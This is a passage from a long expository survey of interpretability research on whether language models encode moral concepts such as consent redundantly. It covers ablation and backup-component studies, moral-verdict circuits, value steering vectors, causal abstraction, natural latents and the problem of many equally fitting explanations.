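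Yavuz's results are consistent with this. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's margin was below 4 points, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory. The neurons' effects were also nearly additive. A scaled sum of the single effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model, and few pairs of neurons showed a clear interaction. In gate terms, these neurons behave mostly like an ADDER. The results show that several sets of neurons can each change the answer, but they don't establish that each set holds it.

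The results also call for caution because Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the margin, without checking that the models would write the other answer. Values from an unrelated question also lowered the margin considerably, so part of the effect is disruption that has little to do with Simba. The method for choosing the 12 neurons favoured those with a visible effect of their own, so it may have missed the most redundant ones.

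In a separate study of Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz showed that a group of neurons can affect a model's answers without carrying the knowledge needed to choose between them. The model had to choose between two capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the margin for the right answer by 27% and had much the same effect on new questions, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. By the usual standards, these results suggest that the neurons carry knowledge of capitals. But when Yavuz gave them the values they had on questions about other countries, the answers hardly changed. The neurons' activity was nearly the same for every question, so it could not have indicated which city was correct.

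A group of neurons could be mistaken for "consent neurons" in the same way. If they supply a steady signal that the model needs to answer any yes-or-no question, setting them to zero would ruin its answers about Maya. Replacing their values with those from a story where Maya refuses would reveal the mistake, because the model would still answer "Yes".

### One fact, separate uses

A concept can also be stored in several places because the model uses it for several purposes. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested this with facts used in more than one task. For each fact and task, the researchers searched for a set of components that was necessary, sufficient and specific to that pair. They found such sets in three models and five datasets, even when they required that sets for different tasks have no components in common.

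A flexible search can turn up odd results in a large network, so the researchers dropped that requirement and measured how much the sets overlapped, dividing the number of components in both sets by the number in either. The overlap between sets for the same fact in two tasks averaged 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for attention heads, which is small but higher than for random sets. Ablating one set lowered performance on its own fact and task by 10% to 93%. Performance on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 2%.

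The other sets don't make up for the loss of one, so they are not backups. Each seems to serve only its own task. A model trained on Anthropic's constitution might likewise use one set of components for consent when it weighs harm and another when it judges deception. A probe would find consent in both sets, but neither set could replace the other. Whether that would still count as one variable is a question for later.

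Apparent copies can also divide up a single task. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examined sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations down into simpler features. In one standard type, about a quarter of the ten most dominant features belonged to pairs that write almost the same direction, but the two features in a pair often respond to different inputs. For consent, one feature might respond to signatures and another to nods, with both writing "she consented". An experimenter who tested only stories with signatures would think the second feature did nothing. However, these features belong to the autoencoder, and the model itself may not divide the work the same way.

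### Redundant and sparse model families

Models may also differ in how redundantly they store concepts. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) followed seven concepts, including negation, credibility and moral valence, through the layers of 35 models. At each layer, Henry took the average vector for texts that express a concept, subtracted the average for texts that don't, and measured how far apart the two groups were relative to the spread within them.

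The separation often peaked more than once. In 34 cases where a concept had both an early and a late peak, Henry compared the directions at the two peaks. For each concept, their average cosine similarity was between 0.12 and 0.41. Random directions would give about 0.02, so the directions are related but far from the same. Henry's data don't show whether the model has two encodings of the concept, perhaps one closer to individual words and one closer to overall meaning, or one encoding whose direction changes gradually from layer to layer.

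Henry also describes the encoding of concepts in the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT families as redundant. In these models, a concept's direction stays in the residual stream through all the later layers, and removing it works about equally well at any of them. Henry calls the encoding in the Qwen and Gemma families sparse, and the choice of layer matters more there.

The families with redundant encoding are all older designs and the others are newer, so any change in how people build models could explain the difference. Henry acknowledges this confound and has not shown that anyone could predict a new model's regime. The removal experiments measured the distance between groups of vectors, and Henry has not tested whether the pattern holds for the models' behaviour.

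"Redundant" may be too strong a word here as well. The residual stream carries forward whatever a layer writes, unless a later layer cancels it. If layer 5 writes the consent direction once, that single copy is still there at layer 20, and it may make little difference at which layer a researcher removes it. To test for more copies, a researcher would have to remove the direction early and check whether later layers write it again, as Zhang and colleagues did with galaxies.

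Even a "sparse" family has alternatives. Of the three models Yavuz tested, Gemma most often had non-overlapping subsets that flipped the answer. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examined four selected heads in the much larger Gemma 4 31B. On one task, zeroing all four raised the error rate only from 5% to 7%, so other heads must have been able to do nearly all of their work. The same four heads were close to essential for three other tasks, where zeroing them raised the error rate from 22–27% to 43–47%, near the 50% expected from guessing.

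### How common copies are, and where they occur

Partial overlap between components is common. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of what many heads compute can be reconstructed from two to five other heads, usually in the same layer, in four models from different families. Using five heads accounted for about 76% of the variation in a head's keys, the vectors that help determine which tokens it attends to. But replacing heads with such reconstructions to save memory lowered scores on standard tests by about five percentage points in two of the models and by more in another. Replacing the values, which a head copies, did much more harm than replacing the keys. Heads seem to be more alike in which tokens they attend to than in the information they copy.

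Complete copies, each able to do the whole job, are harder to find. The best evidence for them is in the first layer of Oskin's model, where large groups of units detect the same simple things. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are nearly complete copies, but they are near the top of the model and have a different job, copying a name that earlier heads have already selected. Late layers generally contain many of the components in sets that are enough to produce an answer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) searched for such sets in a range of models and found 28% to 76% of their components in the last quarter of the layers, compared with the 25% expected if location made no difference.

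For a question like the one about Maya, copies are therefore most likely among early units that recognise words such as "agreed" and late heads that turn a finished judgment into "Yes". Oskin's late layers suggest that a model would spread the judgment itself over many units, none of which could make it alone, but this extrapolates from one small model and from concepts much simpler than consent.

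## What remains of a moral judgment when its known components are removed?

The experiments so far dealt with names, facts, galaxies and line breaks, so applying their results to consent is an extrapolation. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. In 14 models, they removed the attention heads that their search had linked to moral verdicts, and most of each verdict usually survived. It is harder to say whether redundancy was the reason.

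### Moral content, any judgment, or one word

Given the text "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may assign a higher probability to "justified" than to "wrong" as the next word. A component that affects this difference might respond to moral content, to any judgment of somebody's conduct, including their bad manners, or merely to the word "morally". Comparing moral prompts with neutral ones can't separate these possibilities, because the two kinds usually differ in all three respects.

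Liga and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. In the moral pairs, one version is worse in terms of harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty, as when somebody mocks rather than comforts a crying child. In other pairs, a different norm applies, as when somebody forgets rather than inspects the tent before a camping trip, or avoids rather than greets the host at a party. A third group describes things, such as a good or a bad harvest, without any judgment of a person.

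Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing which group each belonged to. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which the annotators largely agreed with the intended labels: 80 moral pairs, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptions. Each pair appeared in two versions, one ending in "is morally" and the other in just "is". Consent is one of the topics, but the paper gives no separate results for it.

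The researchers scored each phrase by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones. The gap is the score of the better version minus the score of the worse one. For example, with made-up scores of 0.7 for comforting the child and −0.1 for mocking the child, the gap is 0.8. Unless stated otherwise, every result below is a change in this gap.

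### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

The researchers had already searched for moral heads with an older set of 73 moral pairs. They patched one head's output at a time from the better version of each pair into the worse one and measured how far the score moved. In each model they kept the ten heads whose effect on moral pairs most exceeded their effect on neutral pairs, and called these the located heads.

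They then tested these heads on the new pairs. Since some pairs move all the heads more than others do, they converted each effect into a share:

share of a head = size of its effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

On average, the located heads' combined share was no larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms, which suggests that they do not specialise in morality. The average ratio of the first share to the second was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it, and no model's ratio exceeded 1.22 in either version. The heads' share was still four to five times that of ten random heads, and they remained important when "morally" was absent. They seem to belong to a general mechanism for judging things good or bad.

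The researchers also tested descriptions of good and bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is at issue. The located heads had the same share on these as on pairs about norms, as long as the prompt didn't contain "morally".

The heads looked moral in the original search because its neutral pairs were a poor comparison. In 13 of the 14 models, the located heads' share was 1.3 to 2.1 times as large on moral pairs as on those neutral pairs. Likewise, a search for consent heads that compared stories about consent with descriptions of the weather could find heads that respond just as strongly to a story about someone who forgets a tent.

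Sparse autoencoder features were even more misleading, because the ones that had separated moral from neutral prompts mostly detected the word "morally". They were 70% to 99% as active on descriptions ending in "is morally" as on moral phrases, and almost inactive on moral phrases without the word.

### How much of the verdict depends on them

To remove the located heads, Liga and colleagues replaced their outputs with averages at every token except the first. These are the median losses across the 14 models:

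| Pairs | Gap lost with "morally" | Gap lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 23% | 18% |
| Other norms | 28% | 21% |

Mean-ablating ten random heads reduced the gap by about 1% on average. Random heads from the same layers as the located ones reduced it by 2% to 3%, so the heads' position in the model doesn't explain the result. In two of the smaller models, however, ablating some random sets of ten heads eliminated the whole gap, so mean ablation can evidently break a model in ways that have little to do with the heads' normal function.

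The researchers also used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection of everyday acts that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Removing the located heads shrank the difference in average score between the two groups by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads shrank it by 1% to 3%. But the models still ranked the scenarios almost as well as before. In the prompt with "morally", the chance that a random acceptable scenario scored above a random unacceptable one fell from 0.90 to 0.86.

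The heads mattered less consistently when the models were shown both versions of a pair as options A and B and had to choose the better one. The models chose correctly about 90% of the time. Removing the located heads lowered this preference by a median of 24% on moral pairs, but did more damage than every random set in only 6 of the 14 models. In two models the preference grew. So a component that matters when a model calls an act wrong may matter much less when the model chooses between acts.

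None of these experiments tests for compensation. The researchers removed the ten heads together but didn't compare the joint loss with the sum of the individual losses. They also didn't search the damaged models for heads that had become more important, whereas Wang and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small.

The figures weakly suggest that the ten heads don't cover for one another. Removing the top head lowered the gap by about 2%, removing the first five by about 10%, and removing all ten by 23%, so the loss per head hardly rises. If the heads did cover for one another, the joint loss should be much larger than the individual losses suggest, as it was for the name movers and their backups. This is only a rough comparison of medians across models, and it can't detect a backup outside the ten.

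The usual formula for self-repair would help little here, because the located heads work almost entirely through later components. Their median direct contribution was about 2% of the difference between positive and negative words.

### Taking away the moral category

A model may use the same heads to judge cruelty and bad manners and still distinguish between them. When the prompt included a few examples and ended in "is a matter of", each of the 14 models gave the highest probability to the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five norms. A linear classifier also predicted the category from the output of the located heads with a median accuracy of 83%, but it did equally well with ten random heads.

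To test whether the category affects the verdict, Liga and colleagues looked for a direction that represents the category in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used a Jacobian lens, which approximates the remaining layers with a linear formula, to estimate how a change in the residual stream affects the next word. This gave them the direction that makes words such as "morality" more likely relative to words for the other norms. When prompts did not contain "morally", removing this direction or replacing it with the one for safety words weakened the moral verdict by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. Verdicts about other norms weakened by about half as much or not at all. When prompts contained "morally", the loss was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

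The small loss could mean that the moral category hardly matters to the verdict, or that the edit removed the category only briefly. Liga and colleagues changed the stream only at the last token and at one depth, so the earlier tokens still contained the information and later attention heads could bring it back, as happened with spatial extent in the astronomy model. The researchers don't report whether the moral direction returned.

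A different direction, which runs from negative to positive answer words, had a far larger effect. When the researchers reversed it three quarters of the way through the model, this reversed most or all of the gap for every kind of pair in five of the eight models. In those five, the verdict depends largely on this one direction by that stage. But the direction represents good and bad in general, and the researchers defined it by the words the model was about to produce. Controlling it doesn't give access to the reason for the verdict, such as whether somebody consented.

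### Neurons whose removal strengthens the verdict

Liga and colleagues also chose the 25 neurons in each layer whose responses differed most between moral pairs and pairs about other norms. They used half of the pairs to choose the neurons, and on the other half they replaced the neurons' activity with its average. In four Llama models, this weakened moral verdicts by 5% to 9% when the prompt didn't contain "morally", and hardly affected other verdicts. But in Gemma-2B, it strengthened moral verdicts by 13%.

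The reversals were larger for neurons that shift most consistently when an acceptable act becomes an unacceptable one. These are the changes in the moral gap for six of the models, after subtracting the effect of removing random neurons:

| Model | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −15% | −13% |
| Gemma-2B | −13% | −21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9% | +12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −3% | +15% |
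| Qwen2.5-7B | +1% | +8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −3% | +31% |

Counterweights like those Ahmad and colleagues found could explain the positive numbers. They also shift reliably when the verdict changes, so this method of choosing neurons would select them. But nobody has measured how these moral neurons respond to varying doses, and replacing hundreds of neurons with averages may have side effects.

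The neurons chosen for their response to moral pairs also tracked the situation more than the morality. The researchers wrote twin pairs that differ only in who bears the consequences, such as a driver leaving either a child's seatbelt or their own unfastened. Removing the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B weakened the verdict by 5.9% when the harm was to others and by 5.4% when it was to the agent alone. Yet the models often distinguished the two cases in their answers. The gap was larger for harm to others in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and smaller in none. The components the researchers had identified account for very little of this difference.

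### Backups, missed parts or a distributed code

With the ten heads removed, about three quarters of the gap remains in a typical model. Other components may have taken over or may already have held copies of the same information. The search may have missed components that mattered all along. Or the judgment may be spread across so many components, each contributing a little, that no ten heads could account for much of it.

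One can separate these explanations by removing a second group of components, both alone and together with the first ten. Suppose the gap is 1.00 in the intact model. With invented numbers, the losses might be:

| Explanation | First ten removed | Second group removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups or copies | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Missed components | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0 |
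| Distributed code | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0 |

If the second group consists of backups, removing it affects the verdict much more once the first ten components are gone. If the search missed the group, removing it has the same substantial effect whether or not the first ten are intact. If the code is distributed, removing any small group has a slight effect in both conditions, and the verdict disappears only after the researcher has removed a large part of the model.

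Conditional co-ablation, with the ten located heads as the primary set, could find the second group. A positive interaction would need a further check, because counterweights also produce one. To check, the researcher could hold every other component at its average and let only the second group vary between the two versions of a phrase. A group that contains a full copy should restore most of the gap by itself, while a counterweight or a small part of a distributed code should not.

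Liga and colleagues did not run this comparison, but their results show that their search missed important components. When they removed the ten heads with the largest shares instead of the ten that had looked most moral, the median loss rose from 23% to 41%. They also searched mainly for heads, although the MLP layers directly contributed far more to the difference between positive and negative words than the heads did.

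Some of the remainder is probably spread thinly. Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads, so the ten located heads would have about 2% of the total effect if all heads contributed equally. Even with five times that share, they would have only about a tenth, and the other nine tenths would be divided among some 500 heads. But small effects measured one head at a time could also come from backups that compensate for each other when one is removed. The surviving judgment is therefore evidence that the located heads are only part of the mechanism, but not yet evidence that the model has a spare one.

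### Values from training and values from instructions

A model can act on a value because training gave it that tendency or because somebody has just told it to. For example, Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that mentions consent, and a company using Claude might write "always ask for consent" in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. If the trained tendency and the response to instructions relied on separate parts of the model, damage to one part could leave the other working.

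Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared them for ten broad values from a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, security and conformity. They took some 26,000 questions that people had asked chatbots and had models answer them with and without a system prompt that favoured one of the values. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each value and each route, the researchers then calculated

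value vector = average stream vector when the value is expressed − average when it is not

They call the vector from answers without the system prompt intrinsic and the other one prompted. The two pointed in partly the same direction. To see what each could do without the other, they removed the overlap. For the intrinsic vector a and the prompted vector p, what is left of a is

a − [(a · p) / (p · p)] × p

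The researchers then added each vector to the stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how much more strongly the model expressed the value. The gains below are averages over ten values and five languages:

| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Intrinsic without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
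| Prompted without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect after the overlap between the two vectors was removed, while the intrinsic vector kept 27%. This suggests that instructions can work through a separate mechanism, while trained values depend mostly on what the two share. But in free-form answers each vector kept about half of its effect, so the difference depends on the test. Part of the losses may also come from the vectors being shorter once the overlap is removed, since a shorter vector of the same kind has less effect.

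The shared part seems to hold most of the meaning. Neurons that write mostly along the shared direction outnumbered those specific to either route, and amplifying them often increased a value's expression the most. The shared directions for the ten values also had roughly the arrangement that Schwartz's theory predicts, with similar values close together and conflicting ones far apart, while the differences between the two routes showed no such arrangement.

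The part specific to the prompted route looks more like general instruction-following than a second copy of the value. When Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one, the result pointed in a similar direction for all ten values. Adding that direction made the model better at following an instruction unrelated to values, about grammatical gender in translations. The part specific to the intrinsic route was associated with more varied wording. A model could therefore have two partly separate routes to the same behaviour but only one representation of the value.

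The researchers added vectors to intact models and removed nothing, so it remains unknown whether either route works without the other. Finding out would require erasing the shared direction and checking whether training and instructions could each still produce the value. The choice of direction would matter, because the best direction for detecting a value isn't necessarily the best one for changing it. Han and colleagues also trained probes that distinguished the two kinds of answers very accurately, but in one comparison, adding a probe's direction raised the questionnaire score by 1.72 points, while adding the difference between the averages raised it by 2.41.

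### Reversing a direction when removing it isn't enough

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tried to remove a moral direction as part of a study of whether models confuse different kinds of good. They found that several do. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, gave a correctly written sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

To find the moral direction, they took the average stream vector for 48 descriptions of good deeds and subtracted the average for 48 bad ones. With the direction d scaled to length one, they edited each stream vector x as follows:

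edited x = x − k × (x · d) × d

Setting k = 1 removes x's component along the moral direction, and setting k = 2 reverses it, so that a value of +3 becomes −3. Removal had no reliable effect in the validation tests, so the researchers used reversal in all their experiments. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, reversal lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, though much of the agreement remained.

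Redundancy could explain why removal failed. If moral information also reaches the rating by other routes, removing one direction leaves those routes working, while reversing it sends a signal that opposes them. This is plausible because research on refusal suggests that several independent directions mediate that behaviour.

The measure could also be responsible. Suppose a good deed gets 3 points through the moral direction and 4 by other routes, and a bad deed gets −3 and −4. In the intact model, the ratings are 7 and −7. Removing the direction makes them 4 and −4, and reversing it makes them 1 and −1. If every deed followed this pattern, the correlation with human ratings would be the same in all three cases, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale. Correlation therefore might not reveal a large loss. Similarly, the models tested on ETHICS lost over a third of the separation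 between acts but little of their ability to rank them. Cho and colleagues don't report results for removal, so the size of its effect is unknown.

Reversing the moral direction also improved some other judgments. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the model's ratings of economic value and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. Cho and colleagues attribute this to removing moral information that was interfering with the ratings. But reversal keeps that information and changes its sign. The reversed signal may instead have cancelled moral information that was reaching the ratings by another route. If so, the improvement would be evidence of a second route. One could test this by varying k gradually and checking whether the improvement peaks where the two signals cancel.

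## Does redundancy show that there is no single variable for a value word?

If moral information reaches a model's answers by several routes, it is tempting to conclude that the model has no single variable for a value word. For consent, the argument would go like this:

1. Several parts of the model each carry enough information about consent to do the job alone.
2. If the model had a variable for consent, the variable would be identical with one part or one direction.
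3. Nothing makes one of these parts the real one.
4. So the model has no single variable for consent.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a similar argument about numbers in 1965. Mathematicians can build the number 2 out of sets in several ways that work equally well for arithmetic, and nothing makes one of them the real 2. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets, and that what matters about 2 is its place in the structure of arithmetic. The corresponding reply for language models is that a variable need not be one part or direction, and that consent is a role that parts of the model play.

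Nobody has yet shown that a model has several parts that are each sufficient for a value word. The near-complete copies that researchers have found do simple jobs such as copying a name, and the studies of moral verdicts didn't test for copies. If a model spread consent over hundreds of weak contributors, none of them would be sufficient, and the argument from redundancy would lack its premise. Even if sufficient copies of consent do exist, it doesn't follow that there is no single variable for it.

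### One variable with several carriers

Researchers who look for variables inside networks mostly rely on a theory called causal abstraction. It specifies when a simple description of causes and effects is true of a much more complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply it to neural networks. The researcher sorts the network's activations into clusters, one for each variable in the simple description, and ignores the rest. For each cluster, a rule translates the joint state of its members into a value of the variable. The description is correct if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

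translation of (network after an intervention) = simple description after the matching intervention

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which no single part is the variable. A small network sees two pairs of objects and has to report whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. Each object has the value 0 or 1, and two units deal with the first pair:

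unit 1 = max(0, first object − second object)

unit 2 = max(0, second object − first object)

| First object | Second object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The objects are the same exactly when the two units are equal. Unit 1 alone isn't enough to tell whether the objects match, because it is 0 both when they match and in one of the cases where they differ. The same is true of unit 2. The network still has a variable for sameness, and a researcher can set it by setting both units.

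This example uses hand-designed weights. In a network that learned the task from data, researchers could not match the variables to any groups of neurons, but found the variables after rotating the coordinates of a layer. A variable in a trained network may therefore correspond to directions that involve many neurons. In the earlier model with two consent heads at different layers, no single direction corresponded to the variable either.

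### When the copies disagree

Suppose two heads in a model, A and B, each write +1 if Maya consented to the blood test and −1 if she refused. Later components use A's output to judge whether the test was acceptable and B's output to answer whether she consented. Under our translation rule, +1 from both heads means "consented" and −1 from both means "refused".

| A | B | Value of the variable | "Did Maya consent?" | "Was the test acceptable?" |
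|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Consented | Yes | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | Refused | No | No |
| −1 | +1 | Undefined | Yes | No |
| +1 | −1 | Undefined | No | Yes |

As long as the heads agree, the model behaves as though it had one variable for consent. To change that variable from "consented" to "refused", a researcher has to change both heads. Changing only head A makes the model answer that Maya consented but that the test was unacceptable. If the model had a single variable, the two answers would always be consistent, so neither value accounts for both.

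Neither "consented" nor "refused" fits the mixed state A = −1, B = +1. If it counted as "consented", the test should have come out acceptable, and if it counted as "refused", the model should have answered "No" to the question about consent. A third value, "conflicting", can't cover both mixed states, because they lead to opposite answers. Giving each mixed state its own value would cover every case, but the variable's four values would then just be the four combinations of A and B, so it would be two variables under one name.

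Causal abstraction does not have to assign the variable a value in the mixed states. An earlier version of the theory, by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, required the translation to cover every state of the network, but Geiger and colleagues allow it to be partial. Under a partial translation, changing A alone can have no counterpart at the level of the variable. Ablating one of two copies is such a change, so odd behaviour afterwards does not refute the claim that consent is one variable.

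A researcher can't dismiss every awkward result as undefined, though, because the translation has to cover every state that the network reaches on actual inputs, as Geiger, Harding and Icard note. Disagreement between A and B is harmless if it happens only when an experimenter causes it. But if they disagree whenever a user types a story in which Maya agrees at gunpoint, the translation has to assign the mixed state a value, and it can't do that with only one variable.

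In practice, the fit is a matter of degree. Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which measures how well the simple description matches the network over a chosen set of interventions. If A and B disagreed on one story in a thousand, we could keep the single variable and treat the exceptions as errors. Many philosophers think something can represent consent only if it can also misrepresent it, so an occasional error doesn't count against the variable, although a regular pattern of disagreement does.

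### How redundancy can fix a variable

Redundancy is sometimes evidence for a single variable. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), redundancy is one of two conditions a concept must meet to guarantee that other minds have an equivalent.

The setting is two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different hidden quantities, which statisticians call latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anybody who knows the value of Bob's can work out hers. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what the agents observe, and let Λ be Alice's latent variable. The two conditions are:

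- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ gives us no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is a natural latent for a box of gas at equilibrium. It meets the redundancy condition because we can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas. It meets the mediation condition because, once we know it, we learn almost nothing about a distant chunk from the detailed motion of the molecules in this one.

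The theorem assumes that Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation, so everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through it. We can work out Alice's Λ from either X₁ or X₂, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's latent variable must contain it.

The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since once you know one of them, it gives you no further information about the other. Alice's guarantee has to hold whatever Bob chooses, so Λ must follow from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. If only one chunk of the gas revealed its temperature, Bob could account for everything the chunks have in common without a concept of temperature.

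This theorem is about latent variables that agents use to explain the world, and not about the parts of a network. To apply it to a language model, X₁ and X₂ would have to be the outputs of two heads over many prompts. Alice and Bob would be two researchers who agree on the statistics of those outputs and on how to divide the model into parts. Each researcher's latent variable would also have to explain everything the two outputs have in common.

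That last assumption is hard to satisfy. Two heads that both record consent may also both record that the story takes place in a hospital. Even if we knew that Maya had consented, the setting recorded by one head would still help us predict the other head's output, so consent would fail the mediation condition. The natural latent would be consent plus the setting and anything else that both heads record. But if A recorded consent and the setting, while B recorded consent and the time of day, consent alone could be the natural latent, as long as the setting and the time were unrelated.

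Small errors don't ruin the result. Suppose that mediation holds exactly, that consent and refusal are equally common in the stories, and that each head correctly indicates which occurred 99% of the time. Each output then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about consent. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent variable leaves at most twice that, about 0.16 bits out of the one bit needed to specify whether Maya consented.

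The conditions can also hold for some distributed codes. One roll of a die tells us little about how the die is biased, but if we roll it 1,000 times, the first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate. Similarly, if hundreds of neurons each carried a faint signal of consent, either half of them might be enough to recover it, though no single neuron would be. Sameness in the two-unit network fails the redundancy condition because it can't be recovered from either unit alone, so a network can have a variable that is not a natural latent over its parts.

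Redundancy therefore helps identify which quantity several parts share. But the theorem concerns only what we can infer from the heads' outputs, so it doesn't show that the model uses that quantity, any more than a successful probe does.

### Too many explanations that fit

If consent is a role that several parts share, it doesn't matter that nothing makes one of them the real one, because we don't have to choose between them. The argument is harder to answer when it is about descriptions of the model rather than its parts. If several incompatible descriptions fit a network equally well, and only some of them include a variable for consent, it is unclear why we should prefer those.

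*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The paper tries two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

One strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's activity was consistent with an average of 536 ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons.

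The other strategy starts from an algorithm, looks for places in the network that match its intermediate steps, and checks the match with interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tested two of 56 candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each of the two.

The problem grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

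These counts combine two kinds of disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Copies would produce disagreement about place, and we have seen that one variable can have carriers in several places. Disagreement about the algorithm is more serious. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second. If both algorithms fit every test, we can't tell from the tests whether the network has a variable for "at least one input is 1".

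In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if the translation from activations to variables can be any reversible function, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. In an experiment, they trained flexible translations to match language models to an algorithm for the task with Mary and John, and got a perfect score even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With a flexible enough translation, a researcher could "find" a variable for consent in a model that has no grasp of the concept.

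Limiting translations to linear ones, such as rotations, avoids this result but assumes that models encode concepts linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a translation to allow. They also found that, as training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match. So trained and random models may really differ, but a perfect score doesn't reveal the difference.

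Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some translation fits. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network does on new inputs. Suppose a child learns the matching task with shapes and faces, and we think the child is comparing the members of each pair. If so, the child should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down. If the child fails, we were wrong to credit them with a general idea of sameness.

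The same test applies to consent. A researcher could find a translation using stories about medical procedures, freeze it, and try it on stories about contracts, photographs and borrowed cars. The translation should keep working if it picks out something the model uses, but would probably fail if it only fitted the medical stories. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that this can succeed. In one study, researchers who located variables with linear translations could better predict how models handled altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

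A network that performs more tasks may also have fewer rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to about four. A language model uses the concept of consent in answers, advice and refusals, and a description of the model has to be right about all three. But larger networks had many more explanations, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger in a language model.

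### Different circuits with the same computation

In real language models, circuits that look different can be interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word and ten more unrelated words, then repeated the first five words, and the model had to respond with the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four levels of frequency and a mixture. They drew three samples for each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

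A circuit here is a set of connections between components. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same word frequency, but a circuit from one sample worked about as well on the test prompts of another, with accuracy between 99% and 102% of the original. Connections found for only one frequency level improved performance on the other levels by 81% to 97% as much as on their own level.

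Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal vectors between prompts with common words and prompts with rare ones. In the four larger models, the answer followed the swapped vector at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts had words of the same frequency. They think the circuits differ because small differences in the input determine which route the search keeps when several are good enough.

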